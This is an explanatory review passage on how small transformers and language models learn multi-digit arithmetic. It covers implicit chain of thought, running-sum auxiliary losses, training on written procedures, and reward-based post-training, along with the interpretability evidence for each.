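In a product of two four-digit numbers, the fourth digit from the right depends on ten products of digits, and the seventh depends on all sixteen. With ordinary training, the model first learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost digit, and later the third from the right. It never learned the four digits in between. The lack of signal that Bachmann and Nagarajan describe doesn't fully explain this failure, because the middle digits kept producing gradients but their loss stopped falling.

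Bai and colleagues found two ways past this plateau. One was to include written steps in the training examples and remove eight tokens of them after each pass through the data, until only the problem and the answer were left. This method is called implicit chain of thought. The other kept ordinary examples but added a target for the running sum. At each answer digit, a weighted sum of the output of each of two attention heads, $z_k^h$, had to match $\hat c_k$:

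$$L = L_{\text{next token}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{2}\sum_{h=1}^{2}\frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=0}^{7}\left(z_k^h-\hat c_k\right)^2 .$$

| Training | Layers | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | about 1% |
| Ordinary | 12 | about 1% |
| Written steps, gradually removed | 2 | 100% |
| Ordinary, with the running-sum target | 2 | 99% |

The two-layer network with ordinary training still got about 81 percent of individual digits right, so its problem was combining all the necessary products.

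Gradually removing the steps changed both the algorithm and where the network did the calculation. In the successful network, attention in the first layer picked out pairs of digits at earlier tokens, including the tokens of the second number, and the second layer collected the results when needed, which looks like pre-caching. Changing a digit in the problem affected the answer's digits as multiplication requires, and probes read the running sum much more accurately than in the failed network. The evidence that the network stores individual products comes mainly from its attention patterns, because Bai and colleagues didn't replace a stored product to see if the answer changed.

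The running-sum target produced a similar pattern, but with one attention head that read all the necessary digits at once. So the two methods reached almost the same accuracy with partly different circuits. To use the extra target, researchers must know a useful intermediate result in advance.

Ordinary next-token training can also teach multiplication. Wu and colleagues' networks learned even longer products this way, but from 10 million examples, more than 100 times as many as the 80,800 that Bai and colleagues used. The additional help may mainly let a small network find the calculation from far less data.

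*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the long-range dependencies in integer multiplication come from writing the digits in a line. If the products of digits are arranged in a grid, each step needs only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. That network is compact in its number of parameters, but the paper changes the architecture along with the format, so it doesn't show what a transformer would learn from the grid alone.

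### Training on written procedures

Networks can also keep writing out the steps, rather than having them removed during training. Lee and colleagues' networks learned three-digit addition perfectly from 2,000 examples that included the digit and carry for each column, and from 1,000 with more detailed steps. They needed more than 4,000 when the examples had only reversed answers. Examples with steps are longer, though, so using fewer of them doesn't necessarily mean training on less text.

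Networks can learn arithmetic even when the written steps they train on are wrong. When Lee and colleagues replaced the digits or carries in these steps with random ones, the networks needed more examples but eventually reached full accuracy. They must have worked out the answers without relying on the random values, perhaps by using the extra tokens for calculation. High accuracy after training on written steps therefore doesn't prove that a network uses what it writes.

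In *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution*, Ben Slama and Armetta (2026) divide the procedure further. They train Llama 3.2-3B separately on multiplying digits, adding carries, extracting digits and joining them, then on complete multiplications that use all four skills. To multiply 5847 by 2, the model writes that 7 × 2 is 14, records the 4 and carries the 1 to the next digit. They report that this training improves the model's ability to carry out algorithms and generalise. By design, it moves the intermediate steps of the calculation into the text.

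The network may later return to doing some of that calculation internally. In *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026) trained a model with 86 million parameters on worked examples in Indonesian. The examples follow GASING, a teaching method that calculates from left to right, the same order in which the model writes. Trained only to predict the next token, the model reached more than 80 percent accuracy on unseen problems.

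Lumbantobing and Situngkir describe three phases of learning. The model first learned to follow the written procedure, and later it could retrieve intermediate results without writing out the steps. They tested whether it depended on the steps by blocking attention from one result to the text it should depend on. If their interpretation is right, further training changed how the model obtained intermediate results as well as its accuracy. But the model could have retrieved common results it had memorised, so retrieval isn't evidence of a more general algorithm.

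### Rewarding correct answers

Companies usually train language models further after next-token pretraining. Dalton tested Olmo-3-7B on sums of two-, four- and six-digit numbers after each of three successive stages of this training. The first stage used example responses, the second used preferences between responses, and the third rewarded responses whose correctness a program could check.

Probes decoded the carries about equally well after the first and third stages, so the reward did not appear to make carries more available inside the model. It isn't clear that the model uses the carries in the form the probes found. Replacing the internal states that should contain a carry never produced the predicted answer in 64 test pairs. A more flexible method, which learned what to replace, succeeded in 1.6 percent of pairs after the first stage and 12.5 percent after the third.

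The written steps did change. When Dalton gave each version's steps to the others, all three were more accurate with the final model's steps than with those from either earlier stage. The final model also depended on statements about carries. Blocking its attention to a pair of statements, one that produced a carry and one that used it, disrupted its answers more than blocking a random pair. Blocking only the statement that used the carry had little additional effect, probably because the model could recover the carry from the statement before it.

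The gain in accuracy is less certain. On the 290 problems that both versions completed with and without written steps, writing the steps raised accuracy by 2.4 percentage points after the first stage and 6.2 points after the third. The 3.8-point difference wasn't statistically significant (95 percent confidence interval −2.1 to 9.7). The comparison also leaves out many of the harder sums, because the final model often didn't finish answering them.

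The three stages used different data as well as different targets, so Dalton's results can't isolate the effect of rewarding correct answers. They show that the usefulness of the written calculation changed, but they show no clear change in the internal algorithm. A better-controlled test would train two copies of the same model on the same sums, one with rewards for correct final answers and the other on written solutions, then compare how each responds when researchers alter a carry.
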